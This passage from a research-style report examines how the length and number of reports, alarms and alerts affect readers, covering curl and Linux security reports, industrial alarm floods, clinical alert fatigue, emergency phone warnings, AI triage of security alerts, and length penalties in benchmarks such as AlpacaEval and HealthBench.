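In *The pressure* (May 2026), Stenberg described receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. For part of October the rate was about ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026. If each report had 2,000 words, one person would need 84 minutes to read a day's ten reports. With a reliable 100-word summary at the top of each, deciding which to read first would take about four minutes, but the team would still have ten problems a day to check.

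The curl project responded mainly by asking people, from 26 October, to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that anyone could help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributes this change entirely to the "avalanche" of reports. In recent years, over 90% of reports had been below high severity.

The Linux kernel's maintainers have a similar problem with duplicates. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the project's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because many people were running the same AI tools on the same code. Duplicate reports waste maintainers' time even when they are concise.

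Linux kernel maintainers have also made a rule about length. Willy Tarreau proposed it in April 2026 to reduce the work of handling AI-assisted reports, and Greg Kroah-Hartman approved it the next day. In the kernel documentation, maintainers now ask reporters to put a clear summary and all the critical details first, to set up their tools to write concisely, and to leave out speculative consequences of a flaw. Maintainers may ignore reports that do not comply, which gives reporters a reason to edit the text themselves.

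Neither maintainer gave figures for the time the rule might save. Putting the summary first seems especially worthwhile because it helps the person sorting reports without removing evidence that the person writing the fix may need.

Stenberg wants a human to write that opening paragraph. This has a benefit beyond brevity, since people who have to explain a flaw in a few sentences may discover that they don't understand it. One of Kramer and colleagues' analysts similarly said that writing incident summaries was a chance to check that the investigation had answered its original questions and that the whole story made sense. An analyst who simply accepts a model's draft could lose that chance.

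## Alerts to operators, clinicians and the public

Readers must understand an alert even faster than an incident update. Within seconds, they should know what is wrong, how urgent it is and what to do. An operator at a chemical plant might see "HIGH PRIORITY. Tank 4 will overflow in about 6 minutes. Close inlet valve V-12." Those 14 words take less than four seconds to read. A language model asked to explain the same alarm could easily write 100 words, starting with the sensor readings and ending with the valve, and the operator would need 25 seconds to find out what to do.

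Most research on alarms, like much of the research on information overload, concerns their number rather than their length. But the two multiply. At average reading speed, $n$ alerts of $w$ words each take

$$\frac{n \times w}{238}$$

minutes to read. Ten alerts of 14 words take about 35 seconds, while ten of 100 words take more than four minutes. An evaluator should therefore know the rate of alerts before judging how much text each can carry.

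### Alarm limits in industry

Process engineers have two main references on alarms, the EEMUA 191 guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association and the American standard ISA-18.2. According to the equipment supplier ABB, the guide first appeared in 1999 and the standard in 2009. The guide is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (EEMUA, 2024).

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm as a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act, so a message that needs no response should not be an alarm. An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes. It ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

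The Energy Institute (2011), a professional body, compared EEMUA's recommendations with actual alarm rates. The last row of the table shows ten minutes divided by the peak number of alarms.

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms a day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 900 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 | 180 |
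| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Seconds per alarm at the peak | 60 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

These figures are at least 15 years old, and the identical 35% for every industry looks like a rough estimate. Suppliers also publish looser targets. Emerson, which sells control systems, lists fewer than 288 alarms a day per operator as a typical target and more than 432 as the point at which to act. Still, practice was far from the recommendation. At the peak rate in oil and gas, an operator who did nothing else had time to read about 11 words per alarm.

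If a third of alarms are labelled high priority, the label no longer helps an operator choose which to deal with first. A language model that tends to call everything urgent would cause the same problem, even if its messages were short.

The explosion and fires at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales on 24 July 1994 show what can happen when operators receive too many alarms at once. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated. Its case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists an excessive number of alarms that made the operators' response less effective. It also lists control panel graphics that gave no overview of the process, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

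Besides the trouble with the alarms, the control system showed a control valve as open when it was shut. A model summarising the alarms that day would have received the same false reading, and might have produced a short, clear but wrong explanation.

### Overridden alerts and missed results

Clinicians receive notifications about test results as well as pop-up warnings about prescriptions. Overload differs between the two because clinicians can leave a notification unopened but usually have to dismiss a pop-up.

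The best-known evidence on notifications is a 2013 survey by Singh, Spitzmueller and colleagues of primary care practitioners at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The patient safety organisation ECRI reported in *"Information Overload" Cited for Missed Test Results in EHRs* (2013) that the 2,590 respondents received an average of 63 test notifications a day. Nearly 70% said this was more than they could manage effectively. The survey also found that 56% thought the system made it possible to miss results, and 30% said they had missed results themselves and that this had contributed to delayed care.

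I.M. Matters (2013) describes a survey that asked practitioners about abnormal results missed in the past year. About half of the 5,001 invited took part. People who had missed a result may have been more willing to answer, but others may have missed one without finding out, so the true share could be above or below the reported 30%.

The survey counted notifications and did not vary their wording. But 63 ten-word notifications take less than three minutes to read, while 63 explanations of 150 words would take 40 minutes.

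Researchers usually measure how often clinicians override pop-up alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study by Phansalkar and colleagues in which override rates for drug interaction alerts ranged from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. It also describes an academic medical centre where clinicians received 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of these clinically insignificant, which leaves about four important alerts per admission. The centre withdrew the system, and a redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%. If the redesign kept all four important alerts, their share rose from one in 12 to one in three.

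*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can also make overriding alerts a habit. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on nurses' own reports, and wards with more alerts probably differ in other ways, such as having sicker patients.

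An override doesn't always mean that a clinician ignored the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a blood pressure alert for patients with chronic kidney disease, which clinicians overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases, the reason they selected was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. These are sensible responses if the clinicians followed through, but a reason picked from a list doesn't show whether they did. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends that managers also monitor response times, the reasons for overrides and what happens to patients afterwards.

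Clinicians sometimes want more alerts. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. But the same participant thought doctors would welcome a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back, because they spend so much of the day thinking about that. This alert would reduce doctors' work even though it would increase the number of alerts they receive.

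These findings are evidence about the number, timing and relevance of alerts. Longer alerts might be easier to override without thinking, but the findings don't show whether they are.

### When longer warnings worked better

The most direct evidence on length comes from warnings to the public, and it partly contradicts the idea that shorter is better.

US authorities can send Wireless Emergency Alerts to mobile phones in an area under threat. In 2019, the Federal Communications Commission raised the limit on these alerts from 90 characters to 360, as Doermann explains in a University of Maryland thesis. At six characters a word, the limit rose from 15 words to 60, or from about four seconds of reading to 15.

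Before the change, *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices* (Bean, Liu and colleagues, 2014) compared a standard 90-character warning with improved versions of 90, 140 and 1,380 characters. Participants reported how well they understood and believed the message, whether they thought that they or others might be hurt, and how likely they were to look for more information before acting. This search for more information, which researchers call "milling", delays people from protecting themselves.

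| Warning | Reading time | High understanding and belief | High sense of personal risk | High intention to look for more information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 90 characters | 4 seconds | 33% | 38% | 54% |
| Improved, 90 characters | 4 seconds | 44% | 59% | 52% |
| Improved, 140 characters | 6 seconds | 43% | 37% | 54% |
| Improved, 1,380 characters | 58 seconds | 80% | 66% | 29% |

"High" here means roughly the upper half of all participants' scores, so the first column doesn't mean 80% of people fully understood the longest warning. The comparison seems to come from the project's laboratory experiment, which had 155 participants, or about 39 for each message. That is too few to distinguish the three shorter warnings reliably, but the longest one did significantly better than the standard one on all three measures.

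Bean and colleagues write that people probably need enough detail about exactly what to do, and that there is "nothing inherently better" about 1,380 characters. Another of their experiments, in which they removed one element of a warning at a time, supports this. Without instructions, 17% of participants scored high on understanding how to protect themselves, compared with 52% for the complete warning. Without a description of the hazard, 33% scored high on understanding the risk, compared with 55% for the complete warning.

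Removing the location had less effect in that experiment, but a vague location caused problems in a real emergency. In a survey after a flood in Boulder, Colorado, more than a quarter of alert recipients said they had not thought the alert was meant for them. Alerts at the time typically gave the location as "in this area".

The benefit of extra text also depended on the hazard. For radiation warnings, 28% of participants had high understanding at 90 characters, 34% at 140 and 62% at 1,380. For warnings about a gunman in a shopping centre, the figures were 33%, 54% and 59%, so 140 characters gave most of the benefit. After reading the gunman warnings, 53% had a high intention to look for more information at 90 characters, compared with 38% at 140 and 52% at 1,380. These comparisons are across separate experiments, but the difference between hazards is plausible. One participant who read a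 short radiation warning said, "I don't know what shelter is," whereas most people know why they should hide from a gunman.

Emergency managers in the same project preferred 140-character warnings. They accepted that only the longest warning told people enough to protect themselves, but doubted that people would read it. The experiments can't settle that question, because participants reported only what they would do and had agreed to read the messages, whereas some people in a real emergency would stop after the first line.

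Later research separates completeness from length more clearly. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared warnings like those officials currently send with warnings built from a standard vocabulary and format. According to Sutton's 2025 slides, *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts*, the researchers assigned 973 New Yorkers to read one of three messages about one of five hazards. People who read the standardised message understood it better, believed it more and were more confident that they could act. They did not differ from the other readers in how easily they could decide what to do or in how much more information they wanted. A replication with 1,676 people in five other cities also favoured the standardised messages.

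The three example messages about a police incident had 31, 33 and 34 words, so length can hardly explain the difference between them. One named no sender and gave the location only as "your area". The messages also told people to do different things, so the experiment does not show which change in content mattered most.

A higher character limit gives officials room for a complete warning, but most of the longer alerts still omit recommended elements. In US Federal Emergency Management Agency data on alerts sent up to April 2022, 21.1% of the 360-character alerts contained every recommended element, compared with 2.9% of the 90-character ones. In *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2023), Olson, Sutton and colleagues urge officials to use the extra characters.

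These results are an exception to "shorter is better", but they don't justify padding, because the extra words told people about the danger and how to escape it.

### Language models that filter and explain alerts

A language model can reduce the number of alerts that reach a person or add an explanation to each one. Most recent tests come from security operations centres, where analysts check alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers.

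Filtering alerts saves a lot of reading but can hide attacks. In a simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a model decided which alerts analysts should see. It cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence included part of an attack. This left no alert in the queue for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the detection software had caught. A simulation can't show how much time analysts would have saved, or whether they would have noticed those attacks themselves.

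*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports more favourable results. GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, correctly identified nearly all the false alarms in two test sets while still catching most real attacks. But the paper tested models alone, on 135 alerts, and half the alerts in the larger set were real attacks. In practice, alert queues usually contain a far higher proportion of false alarms.

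*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested filtering and explanation together on 167 professional security analysts. Bono works at Microsoft, which makes the agent. Each analyst judged 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. A control group saw them in random order. A second group saw the emails the agent considered malicious first, along with its verdicts and a brief explanation of each. A third group got the same order as the second but didn't know an AI had chosen it.

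If analysts checked only the emails the agent classified as malicious, those who could see its verdicts would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Comparing the second and third groups, Bono attributes 83% of this gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the verdicts and explanations. When analysts went through all 25 emails, they took about 51 minutes with the agent and 57 without, a difference that could be due to chance. (The paper labels these figures as seconds per email, but they fit its other results only as minutes per queue.) Bono does not report how long the explanations were.

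To test what happens when the agent is wrong, Bono relabelled some malicious emails as harmless and attached a plausible explanation. Analysts who could see the agent's verdicts missed 46% of these emails, while the control group missed 17%. Either the explanation or the verdict alone may have misled them. The emails also came later in the queue, when analysts expected harmless ones. The paper does not give the third group's results on these emails, which would help separate the causes.

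Bono concludes that analysts gain little from checking emails the agent has cleared, and recommends letting the agent close them. This would save time, but nobody would catch the threats the agent wrongly cleared. Analysts who saw its verdicts still caught just over half of those threats.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) comes closest to testing a short alert with detail on request. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style of explanation.

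| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bar showing the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| A written reason of two or three sentences | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| What would have changed the AI's verdict | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| A confidence bar, with reasons on request | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The layered version produced the most correct decisions but took 2.4 seconds longer than the written reason. With 96 decisions per style, the difference between 71% and 82% is only about 11 decisions. The layered version also contained more information than the bar or the written reason alone, so researchers would need to show another group the same information all at once to find out whether layering itself helps. Rajhans doesn't report missed attacks separately from false alarms, which is a serious gap because the two errors have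 such different consequences.

Some participants found the written reasons fast to read, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Short text can therefore still mislead people.

In medicine, the largest test involves AI Consult, which checks patient records at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes its alerts. The model returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician can open, and red as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

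In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The developers then made the checks automatic. They found that clinicians started ignoring the alerts if red appeared too readily, such as whenever part of a patient's history was missing, so the developers made the threshold more lenient. Even so, the share of visits that began with a red response fell only from 45% to 35% over the study. The researchers interpret the fall as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid the problems.

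Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Several of the researchers worked at Penda or at OpenAI, whose model the tool used. A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients. The University of Birmingham, which helped run it, reports better clinical decisions but no significant change in patients' short-term outcomes. According to ReachMD, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Because failures were rare, the trial could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Both studies compared the tool with no tool, so neither shows whether brief alerts work better than long ones.

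There is much less evidence from industrial control rooms. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), models handled upsets in a simulated plant. The researchers assumed a three-minute delay before each action took effect, and no operator had to read anything. *NuHF Claw* (2026) describes support for operators in a nuclear control room, but software estimated their workload. Whether a model's explanations help or distract people during an alarm flood is still unknown.

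### A short first layer in a fixed order

An alert should probably start with a short message that is enough to act on, with the evidence and reasoning available on request. For Tank 4, that message would be the 14 words about the overflow and the valve. The operator could then open the level readings, the likely cause and the related alarms.

The first layer can be shorter when the reader already knows what to do. A trained operator knows how to close a valve, but a member of the public may not know how to shelter from radiation and needs the instructions immediately, so putting them behind a link would be risky. In the Boulder flood survey, 35% of people who received a link didn't follow it, and those who did spent an average of 48 minutes on the linked pages. People who received a link also reported avoiding flood areas sooner, but the survey was not an experiment, and other differences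 between the messages could explain this.

The first layer should also keep its contents in the same order, so that regular readers know where to look. There is less evidence about which order is best. Sutton's template for public warnings gives the sender, hazard, location, time, likely impact and protective action, then a link. For 90-character warnings, Bean and colleagues found a weak advantage in putting the action straight after the sender. In longer warnings, describing the hazard before the action seemed to work better.

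A fixed order also makes it safer to cut text when alerts come too fast. In the simulated plant, software followed a fixed order of priority to shorten its reports to the model during alarm floods. The same rule could ensure that alerts to a human operator lose the background before they lose the instruction. *AlertGuardian* (2026), a system for engineers who run cloud services, similarly lists at most five of the most relevant alerts in its summary.

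Many readers will rarely open the second layer. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study in which 45 security analysts asked a language model 3,090 questions over ten months, or about seven a month each. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) mentions an explanation tool that analysts seldom used and that didn't improve their accuracy. This is fine if the first layer is enough, but a developer shouldn't rely on the second layer to correct a misleading first one.

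In a bad alarm flood, a model would help more by grouping alarms that share a cause than by rewording them, as long as it did not hide the one that mattered. If 220 alarms arrived in ten minutes, an operator would need 13 minutes to read them, even if each were as short as the one for Tank 4.

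## Scoring excess length and missing content together

A plain preference score is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's output to another's. A hospital or a law firm can't use it to decide whether to approve a system, partly because it changes so much with length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) used a model to compare answers to 805 everyday instructions. The baseline was GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers, which score 50% against themselves by definition. GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with that baseline when told to answer with as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise but still give all the necessary information.

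The score also combines every quality into one vote. Suppose a new system's patient summaries win 70 of 100 comparisons with the current system's. They might be more accurate or just longer, and five of the 100 might leave out a drug allergy. Those five omissions would reduce its wins by at most five. Both systems could also be unfit for use, since a win rate only compares them.

An evaluator therefore needs a score for length, a score for missing content, and a rule for combining them. Four existing kinds of measure can help, though none was designed for incident updates or court filings.

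### Excess length over a shortest sufficient answer

The simplest measure subtracts the length of the shortest sufficient answer from the length of the actual one. Borisov and colleagues do this in YapBench, the benchmark they built from their 304 prompts. If a model's answer has $L$ characters and the shortest sufficient answer has $B$, the excess is

$$\max(0,\; L - B)$$

The shortest answer to "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" is "Jupiter", which has seven characters. A 200-character reply about Jupiter's diameter and moons has an excess of 193 characters, even if every word is true.

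The prompts fall into three groups: 60 vague or empty messages, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for one line of code. A model's overall score is the average of its median excess length in each group. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest score of the 76 models, 23 characters. GPT-5.2 came ninth with 87. Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation between release date and score was only 0.21 across the 57 models with known dates. That would explain about 4% of the variation and could easily be due to chance.

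Models also differed in which kinds of prompt made them wordy. GPT-5.2's median excess was 190 characters on vague messages and 21 on code, while GPT-4.1 mini's was 30 on vague messages and 155 on code. A model's overall rank on YapBench is therefore a poor predictor of how long its discharge summaries will be.

A hospital can apply the same method to its own documents. Two clinicians could each write the shortest sufficient summary for each of 50 patient records, then compare their versions and settle the differences. At 15 minutes a record, the writing would take 25 hours of clinicians' time in total.

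The formula cannot detect omissions. Any answer shorter than the baseline scores zero, the best possible score, even if it is empty. Borisov and colleagues didn't check whether answers were correct, because almost any assistant can answer questions as simple as which planet is largest. Skipping this check is reasonable for their prompts but would be dangerous for patient records.

ConCISE, a metric published in 2025, needs no baseline. As Borisov and colleagues describe it, language models compress the answer in several ways, and a model judge checks that each shorter version keeps the meaning and the named people, places and things. The more a model can compress an answer, the more redundant the answer probably was. The metric could help screen thousands of notes, but the result depends on which model does the compressing and how the evaluator instructs it. ConCISE also takes the original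 answer as its standard, so compression should preserve a concise account of a 1998 knee operation even if nobody needs it, and won't restore an allergy that the original left out.

### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues tried to repair the preference score. They estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as those of the model it competes with. To do this, they fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

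$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{d}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ again turns a number into a probability. The first term, $\theta$, is the model's general advantage over the baseline model. The second term depends on the difference in length between the two models' answers, $L_m - L_b$, divided by $d$, the typical spread of such differences. The tanh function flattens large differences, so being 4,000 characters longer has little more effect than being 2,000 characters longer. The last term accounts for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline.

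The researchers then delete the length term and average the resulting probabilities, which gives the length-controlled win rate. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes longer answers and its length term is 0.5. The model judge would pick the longer answers 62% of the time. Without the length term, the figure falls to 50%.

The correction made it harder to win by writing more, as these win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's standard answers show.

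| Model and instruction | Plain win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, standard | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, concise | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Claude 2.1, standard | 15.7% | 25.3% |
| Claude 2.1, detailed | 24.4% | 30.3% |

Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points by switching from concise to detailed answers. Some of that gain may be deserved, because concise answers can leave out useful detail, but the regression can't separate such detail from padding. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) likewise found that one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the requested length.

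Across 38 models, the correction raised the score's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes on pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected score therefore better predicts what visitors to that site will prefer. But those visitors seldom have to act on an answer within two minutes, so their votes are weak evidence of how well a document would serve someone at work.

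For such documents, the method's main weakness is that it neutralizes the effect of length but doesn't penalize excess length. If one system conveys a patient's history in 150 words and another conveys the same facts in 450, an ideal length-controlled win rate is 50%, even though a clinician with two minutes would want the shorter version.

The method can also underpenalize omissions. Suppose a developer cuts off its model's answers whenever the model is doing badly. The losses would then coincide with short answers, and the regression would attribute them to length and discount them. Dubois and colleagues reduced this risk by discouraging large values of $\phi$, so that the regression attributes losses to the model first. They kept this safeguard weak to avoid distorting ordinary results, so a summary that is short because it omits three diagnoses could still get some undeserved credit.

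### HealthBench's charge for length

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, penalizes length. An answer's score is the points it earns on a rubric written by physicians, minus any penalties, divided by the points available. HealthBench Professional has 525 newer conversations, which physicians wrote while testing an assistant for clinicians. In about a third of them, the physicians were trying to make the assistant fail.

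The length-adjusted score for an answer with $L$ characters is

$$s - c\,(L - 2000)$$

where $s$ is the rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points and a shorter one gains them. The rate $c$ is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard. Those are easier to compare as points out of 100 for every 500 characters, which is how OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the rates for all four versions of the test:

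| Version | Points deducted per 500 extra characters |
|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 |

The highest rate is about 20 times the lowest, but 500 characters take about 21 seconds to read in any version, so the rates can't consistently reflect the value of the reader's time. They probably reflect how many points a model can gain by writing more. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the method, describes HealthBench Professional as estimating how score varies with length at different levels of verbosity. The low rate for HealthBench Consensus fits this explanation, because recent models already score about 95 there and have little left to gain.

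The length penalty mainly cancels an advantage that longer answers have under a rubric. Its effect is closer to Dubois and colleagues' aim than it first appears, although it also lowers the score of a wordy model whose extra text earns no points.

### How the adjustment changes the ranking of KMed-31B

Results for NAVER's medical model KMed-31B show how much a length adjustment can affect scores. Its developers built it from Google's open model Gemma-4-31B and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The table gives results on HealthBench Hard when the models answer without a separate reasoning stage. The lengths are calculated by dividing the points each model gained or lost from the adjustment by the adjustment rate.

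| Model | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment | Characters per answer | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.87 | 25.25 | 4,100 | 2 min 50 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.59 | 41.21 | 1,700 | 1 min 10 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.29 | 31.97 | 2,800 | 2 min |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.95 | 18.50 | 2,600 | 1 min 50 s |

KMed-31B ranks first before the length adjustment and third after it. Its average answer is about 2,100 characters over the allowance, which lowers its score by roughly 16.5 points at 0.00784 points per character. GPT-5.6 Sol gains 2.6 points because its average answer is about 300 characters under the allowance.

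The training that turned Gemma-4-31B into KMed-31B raised the unadjusted score by 18.9 points and the length-adjusted score by 6.8, about a third as much. HealthBench also grades communication quality, where KMed-31B scored just 3 points lower than Gemma-4-31B although its answers were about 60% longer. A rubric that includes a criterion for clear writing can therefore still penalize extra length very little.

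Whether a ranking like this is trustworthy depends on the rate. For any two systems, an evaluator can work out the rate at which they tie:

$$c^* = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{L_1 - L_2}$$

KMed-31B and GPT-5.6 Sol tie at a length penalty of about 0.7 points per 500 characters, and GPT-5.6 Sol wins at any higher penalty. The actual penalty is 3.92, so the reversal is fairly secure. On HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 67.94 to 62.36 before the length adjustment and trailed by 57.76 to 59.08 after it. Those two tie at about 1.2 points per 500 characters, and the actual penalty is 1.47, so a slightly lower penalty, for readers who mind length less, would put Claude Opus 5 ahead again.

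This formula omits the 2,000-character allowance. The allowance shifts every system's score by the same amount, so it affects whether a system passes a fixed threshold but not which of two systems ranks higher.

### Answer lengths in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI now reports length-adjusted results in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared in early September, and OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench figures later that month. The table combines the corrected figures with earlier models' results from the GPT-5.6 card.

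| Model | Professional: before | Professional: after | Characters | Hard: before | Hard: after | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 3,616 | 41.6 | 34.7 | 2,880 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.0 | 39.6 | 4,863 | 41.4 | 25.4 | 4,049 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 3,818 | 33.8 | 31.5 | 2,289 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 60.5 | 3,228 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 1,751 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.2 | 64.7 | 3,185 | 34.2 | 36.6 | 1,697 |

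On HealthBench Professional, GPT-6 Astra's answers scored 17 points higher than GPT-5's and were 12% shorter, so GPT-6 Astra ranks higher however heavily length is penalized. Its answers still take about 2 minutes 14 seconds to read, which is longer than the clinician at the start of this reference had for the whole task.

The results on HealthBench Hard are harder to interpret. Before the length adjustment, GPT-6 Astra scored 7.4 points lower than GPT-5. It ranks higher afterwards only because its answers are about 1,200 characters shorter. The two models would tie at a penalty of about 3.1 points per 500 characters, not far below the official penalty of 3.92. GPT-6 Astra is better for a busy reader if the lost points were for optional details, but it may be worse if some were for warnings that a patient needed. The adjusted score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

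OpenAI considers HealthBench Professional more informative for current models because gains on it have better predicted gains on the company's other tests. But the ambiguity would affect any system whose answers got shorter as its score fell.

Scores from different organisations aren't comparable either. GPT-5.6 Sol's adjusted score on HealthBench Hard is 33.1 in OpenAI's table and 41.21 in NAVER's. NAVER used a different model judge and may have run the model with different settings. The answers were about the same length in both, so length doesn't explain the gap.

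### Why the formula fails for short documents

An allowance of 2,000 characters is no use for an emergency alert limited to 360. At HealthBench Professional's rate, a 360-character alert would gain 4.8 points for brevity. If a model padded it to 1,080 characters, the alert would take 45 seconds to read instead of 15 but would still gain 2.7 points, only 2.1 fewer. Even with a lower allowance, the rate would be far too small for alerts to an operator who has seconds to act.

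The bonus for short answers creates the opposite problem, because it can reward a model for leaving things out. At HealthBench Hard's rate, deleting a 500-character paragraph raises the score whenever that paragraph earned fewer than 3.9 points. The paragraph could be trivial, or it could contain a warning that the rubric underweights. Under the formula, a blank answer with no points for content would score 15.7. The version of KMed-31B trained by adding up rubric criteria scored lower, at 3.82 after the adjustment.

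That extreme case is unlikely to matter much in practice. *MDIA* (2026) reports how a diagnostic system's scores on HealthBench Professional varied with answer length. Before any adjustment, answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 68 points, those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 71, and those under 2,000 averaged only 47. The largest possible bonus on that test is 5.9 points, much too small to make up for a 21-point deficit. Brevity may not have caused all of the deficit, since the short answers may have been to harder questions, but *MDIA* also reports that short answers tended to omit key content.

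They then told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789. At the benchmark's penalty rate, that reduction would add 4.7 points to the score even if the content stayed the same. Clinicians may well benefit from the shorter answers, but the target came from the benchmark's penalty, and nobody had asked clinicians how long the answers should be. A local evaluator who publishes a length formula should expect vendors to tune their answer lengths to it too.

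*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that transcribes scanned documents. Its developers multiply the scores for content by a factor that falls when the output is much too short or too long, so an output with no correct content earns nothing for its length. They avoided subtracting a penalty for short outputs because this could give an empty transcription a higher reward than one with half the page.

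### Setting a local price for length

A hospital or company can set its own allowance and rate, and should drop the bonus. A suitable formula for a rubric score $s$ out of 100 is

$$s - c\,\max(0,\; L - L_0)$$

where $L_0$ is the allowance. Outputs below the allowance neither gain nor lose.

The allowance should come from the shortest sufficient versions that experts wrote. Zhao and colleagues instead used the median length of ten models' default answers, calculated separately for two kinds of question. This takes little work and suits their purpose of comparing models, but the allowance will be too large if every model is wordy.

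A fixed allowance is also unfair when cases differ. A patient with a broken wrist needs a shorter summary than one with heart failure, diabetes and 14 drugs. The transcription model's developers handled this by using the ratio between the length of each output and the length of its reference text. They added 250 characters when calculating the ratio so that a few extra words on a nearly empty page wouldn't count as a large excess. A hospital that already has an expert version of each test record could do something similar.

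Zhao and colleagues set the rate with a method that is easy to copy. They asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed interpretations of the same laboratory reports and other clinical cases, then fitted a straight line to the average score and average length under each instruction. The slope is the number of points a model gains by writing more. It ranged from 4.2 to 7.9 points per 1,000 characters, depending on the model and the type of case, and they used the average, 5.8, as the rate.

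With that rate, the ranking of ten models on real laboratory reports stayed the same. On simpler cases, Kimi-K3 replaced Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro in second place. The rate isn't suitable for English documents because the answers were in Chinese, where a character carries much more information than an English letter.

Suppose a hospital tries this with 100 of its own records and an allowance of 150 words. The middle column of scores below uses the fitted slope of 3 points per 100 words.

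| Average length | Score before adjustment | After a charge of 3 points per 100 words | After a charge of 5 points per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 74 | 74 | 74 |
| 300 words | 80 | 75.5 | 72.5 |
| 450 words | 83 | 74 | 68 |

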